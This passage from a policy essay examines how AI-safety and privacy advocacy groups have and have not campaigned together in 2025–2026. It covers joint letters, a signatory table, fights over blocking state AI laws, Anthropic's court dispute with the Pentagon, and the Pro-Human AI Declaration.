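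The vote counts in Congress partly support that objection. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. The measures he expects to be popular in both parties include protecting models from theft, export controls and incident reporting. A safety group that added a long list of privacy demands might lose some of those Republicans.

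It might also gain some, depending on the demand. Guariglia supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would limit government data purchases. The bill passed the House in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties.

A more concrete conflict arose over state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would make frontier developers hire outside auditors to judge whether the developers' precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In exchange, it would block state laws on AI development for three years. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, safety advocates split over whether to accept. Those in favour thought that waiting for a better bill would take too long. EPIC, which was fighting to keep state laws alive, would see acceptance as an ally trading away something that wasn't theirs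 to give. Trahan's November plan would narrow the dispute by letting states keep laws stronger than the federal one, though EPIC might still object to how officials decide which law is stronger.

A safety group that wants AI companies to keep logs for 30 days will also find it awkward to campaign with privacy advocates who want them to keep none. But the two groups could work together on the problem Toh raises without settling this disagreement, because monitoring a company's internal agents doesn't involve customers' chats.

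### Money and ties to AI companies

Some of the mistrust is about funding. The EFF says that it has more than 30,000 dues-paying members, gets over 80% of its funding from donations below $10,000 and receives less than 5% from corporations, so it can attack an AI company without worrying much about its budget. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. A privacy campaigner who sees those names may conclude that the industry is behind the whole cause.

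Public accounts could confirm or refute that for any particular group, and a safety organisation that takes no money from AI companies would benefit from publishing the figures. Publishing them won't do much to reduce the dislike that Aaronson joked about. A campaigner who has spent ten years on police databases may resent hearing that the real danger is a future machine, and a safety researcher who takes Hubinger's odds seriously may resent the phrase "sci-fi".

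## When have the two communities campaigned together, and what came of it?

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than by AI companies. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that sets minimum requirements but lets states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which lobbies for rules on advanced AI, signed and published the letter.

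Seven more of the twenty work mainly on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode. The rest include consumer and good-government groups such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The closest to a privacy group is Demand Progress Action, a progressive campaign organisation that has long opposed government surveillance.

The EFF, EPIC, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, did not sign. None of the four seems to have said publicly whether anyone asked it to, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. The wording may have put some of them off, since the signatories declare that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and a group can want audits without believing that. But groups also miss letters for practical reasons,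 such as a short deadline.

Congress has not passed the standards. In an earlier appeal, on 30 July, staff from several of the same organisations joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in asking President Trump to investigate the Hugging Face break-in with help from independent auditors. By mid-September Senator Josh Hawley was leading an investigation, but Trump had called the fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

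### Who signed what

This table covers the signatories of five joint statements from 2025 and 2026, as a check on organisers' frequent claim that their coalitions are broad. It counts a group and its lobbying arm or education fund as one, and leaves out staff who signed only for themselves.

| | People's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Against blocking state laws (June 2026) | On the White House framework (9 September 2026) | To Senate leaders (16 September 2026) |
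|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | – | – | – | – | – |
| EFF | – | – | – | – | – |
| EPIC | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CDT | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Fight for the Future | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Encode | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
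| Demand Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first five groups all defend privacy, and none of them appears on the same list as the Center for AI Safety, Encode or the Future of Life Institute. Public Citizen and Demand Progress, which work on many causes, appear on every list and connect the two communities more than any specialist group on either side does.

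The People's AI Action Plan barely counts as a joint campaign, because its launch list includes three of the privacy groups in the table but none of the safety groups. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, launched it with more than 90 organisations, including unions and climate groups, to oppose the plan that the White House was about to publish. More organisations joined later, including New America's Open Technology Institute (*OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

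The signatories agreed that AI policy should serve the public instead of technology billionaires. They left concrete proposals to each member organisation, so a nurses' union and a privacy group did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Despite their campaign, the White House published its own plan.

### Three attempts to block state AI laws

The largest coalitions have formed against proposals to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, more than 140 organisations asked House leaders to drop a measure that would have blocked state and local AI laws for ten years, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

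The victory was incomplete. EPIC's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the White House revived part of the idea three weeks later. Under the White House plan, officials were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some federal funding.

Supporters of a ban then tried to add one to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations, including Mozilla, objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The EFF sent its own letter. Congress published the bill that December without the ban.

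It's hard to know how much credit the campaigners deserve. State legislators and attorneys general also fought the bans and had their own powers to protect. The 99 to 1 vote included nearly every Republican senator, and a coalition of mostly progressive groups is unlikely to have persuaded them all.

The third attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft that combines outside audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. In June 2026 more than 130 groups opposed it. The privacy groups included Fight for the Future, the international digital rights group Access Now, and Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy. The Alliance for Secure AI was the only prominent safety group among them.

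The draft's supporters say that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. Demand Progress' jointly signed *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argues that the distinction between deployment and development would not hold in practice. If a state forbade AI to help anyone build a biological weapon, a company would probably comply by training its model to refuse, and could then argue in court that the state had regulated development. Even if the company lost, a state attorney general with a small budget might hesitate to bring the next case.

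The signatories overstate their argument when they claim that only training can stop a model from doing something dangerous. Anthropic, for example, passes some risky questions to a weaker model without retraining the stronger one. Their warning about expensive lawsuits is still sound, because a company can sue even when its case is weak.

Congress has not passed the draft. In September, Obernolte and Trahan were among ten representatives who urged House leaders to take up AI legislation quickly, but the House was about to leave for the midterm elections. Trahan's November plan would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, which is close to the request in the June letter, though she may have changed her mind for other reasons. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse.

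The June and 16 September letters both ask Congress to set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Fight for the Future and the Future of Life Institute made this demand separately, each signing a different letter.

### The secret rules for reviewing models

In May 2026 a group of mostly conservative activists asked Trump to require safety tests of the most powerful models before release. Staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names no signatory from a privacy group. On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that led to a voluntary review process rather than required tests.

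In August, the White House showed its framework for these reviews only to selected technology companies. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and CDT led the letter, which is the clearest partnership between a safety group and a privacy group so far. Other signatories included Restore The Fourth, which campaigns against government surveillance, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which both favour free markets.

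These groups could want the same document for different reasons. A safety group would want to know whether the tests are any good, while a privacy group might ask what the government does with early access to a powerful model. A free-market group would worry that secret rules favour the largest companies, a concern that appears explicitly in the letter.

Americans for Prosperity is allied with the other groups only on this demand. In January it had led a letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws. Thirteen of the groups that joined it in September had signed the June letter against a temporary ban.

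The Next Web raises the best objection to publication, which is that hostile governments could learn what the reviewers check and what they miss. It also says the coalition doesn't address this, which is a little unfair because the signatories accept that officials may withhold some parts for national security. A government can publish what a review covers without publishing the specific tests.

The letter does not appear to have persuaded the White House. A lawsuit may have a better chance, since a judge can order officials to hand over documents. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

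### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 privacy groups also defended an AI company, Anthropic, in court. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. When Anthropic still refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems and barred contractors from using them in defence work. No American company had received this label before, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026).

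Anthropic sued in California and Washington because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In the Washington case, the ACLU and CDT asked to support the company in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The ACLU warned that it is dangerous to force AI companies to provide tools for domestic mass surveillance. The EFF filed briefs with other groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which defends free speech.

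The two courts reached opposite results, mainly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August the judge ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that definition. The judge also found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

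The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, holding that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but considered them irrelevant.

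This is the latest ruling, but it may not stand. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

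People worried about catastrophic AI risk also have a stake in the outcome. If motive doesn't matter, the Washington court's reasoning might apply to a model that refuses to help design a pathogen as well as to one that refuses to spy. Developers who sell to the military would then have a reason to build fewer refusals into their models.

However, the privacy groups' free-speech argument could also be used against safety laws. The EFF agrees with Anthropic that the government may not force a private company to rewrite its code to serve government ends. A law requiring developers to train their models to refuse pathogen requests would also make companies change their code. A court could treat a general safety rule differently from punishment for speaking out, but a company that dislikes the binding standards in the 16 September letter may well quote the briefs that privacy groups wrote for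 Anthropic.

### A declaration with something for everyone

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the best example of the two communities agreeing on what they want as well as what they oppose. It dates from a January meeting in New Orleans, and the public version followed in March. One of its 33 principles would prohibit developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Another would let people see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets and anything an AI has inferred about them.

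Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Marc Rotenberg. Whittaker's signature is notable because the declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence, and she had criticised people who take AI seriously only when it threatens the privileged. She could have signed for the sake of the other principles, so this doesn't show that she now expects a catastrophe. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama, also signed.

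The principles could attract so many signatories partly because they don't specify which one takes priority when two conflict. One principle is that investigators should be able to find out why an AI caused harm, and another is that people should be able to delete their data. Suppose a man deletes the conversation in which a chatbot helped him plan a murder. The company then has to break one of the two principles, and privacy and safety campaigners might well disagree about which.

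The declaration has not yet led to any law. The Future of Life Institute backed its message with an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

### Why it is easier to agree on a "no"

An invented example shows how quickly agreement becomes unlikely as a proposal gets more detailed. Suppose each of 20 groups has a 95% chance of accepting any one provision, and every decision is independent. The chance that all 20 accept a single provision is about 36% (0.95^20). The chance that they all accept a bill with five provisions is about 0.6%, so the organisers have to lose some groups or delete some provisions.

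Groups that sign a letter against a bill only have to agree that it shouldn't pass, and they can have different reasons for opposing it. Blocking a bill in Congress is also easier than passing one, because opponents need to stop it in only one chamber, while supporters have to get it through both and usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

Privacy campaigns have drawn support from groups with different motives before. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) cites the economist Richard Ruggles, who observed in 1968 that two very different groups were worried about privacy. One cared about civil rights, and the other was made up of wealthy people who resented telling the government about their finances and employment practices. Both could oppose a large government database. But civil rights campaigners would have needed some of those employment records to prove discrimination,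 so a law that kept them secret might have split the alliance. Opponents of the Clipper chip in the 1990s were similarly mixed, since some wanted privacy and others wanted sales.

Ozer also describes a case in which people did agree on a design, the right to privacy that Californians added to their constitution in 1972. It protects them against businesses as well as the government. Civil rights, antiwar and women's groups, among others, were under surveillance at the time, and many of their activists knew it. Ozer argues that this shared experience helped build support for strong privacy law. By the mid-1970s the movements had lost much of their power, and Americans mostly got notices and consent boxes instead of limits on data collection.

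This is a single history rather than a comparison of coalitions, and Ozer is herself a campaigner who founded the technology programme at the ACLU of Northern California. Still, it suggests why the alliances of 2026 have struggled to do more than oppose things. Most privacy campaigners have experienced surveillance or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 gave safety groups a real event to cite, though the victims were mainly companies and governments.

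### What the letters leave out

The joint letters of June and September 2026 all ask for a state government, the public or an independent auditor to have power or knowledge that the AI companies or the White House would rather keep to themselves. People who distrust the companies can support this whether they worry about biased hiring or about extinction.

None of the letters includes a request to limit the personal data that an AI company may collect. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) criticized the draft for failing to protect people's data. The federation signed the June letter two weeks later, but the letter doesn't include that criticism.

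The letters also omit the subjects on which the two communities are most likely to disagree: how long a company should keep conversations, whether it should check its customers' identities, whether chips should report their location, and whether developers may publish the most dangerous models. Leaving these out probably helped the letters attract more signatories.

The two communities haven't asked Congress in any joint letter to limit what AI agents may access. This omission is stranger, because such a limit wouldn't divide them in the same way. Fight for the Future wants an agent to get only the data that a request requires, and Stix and colleagues, who study loss of control, recommend giving an AI only the permissions its task needs. If Congress granted every request in the June and September letters, the electricity company could probably still let its complaints agent read the engineers'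 email.
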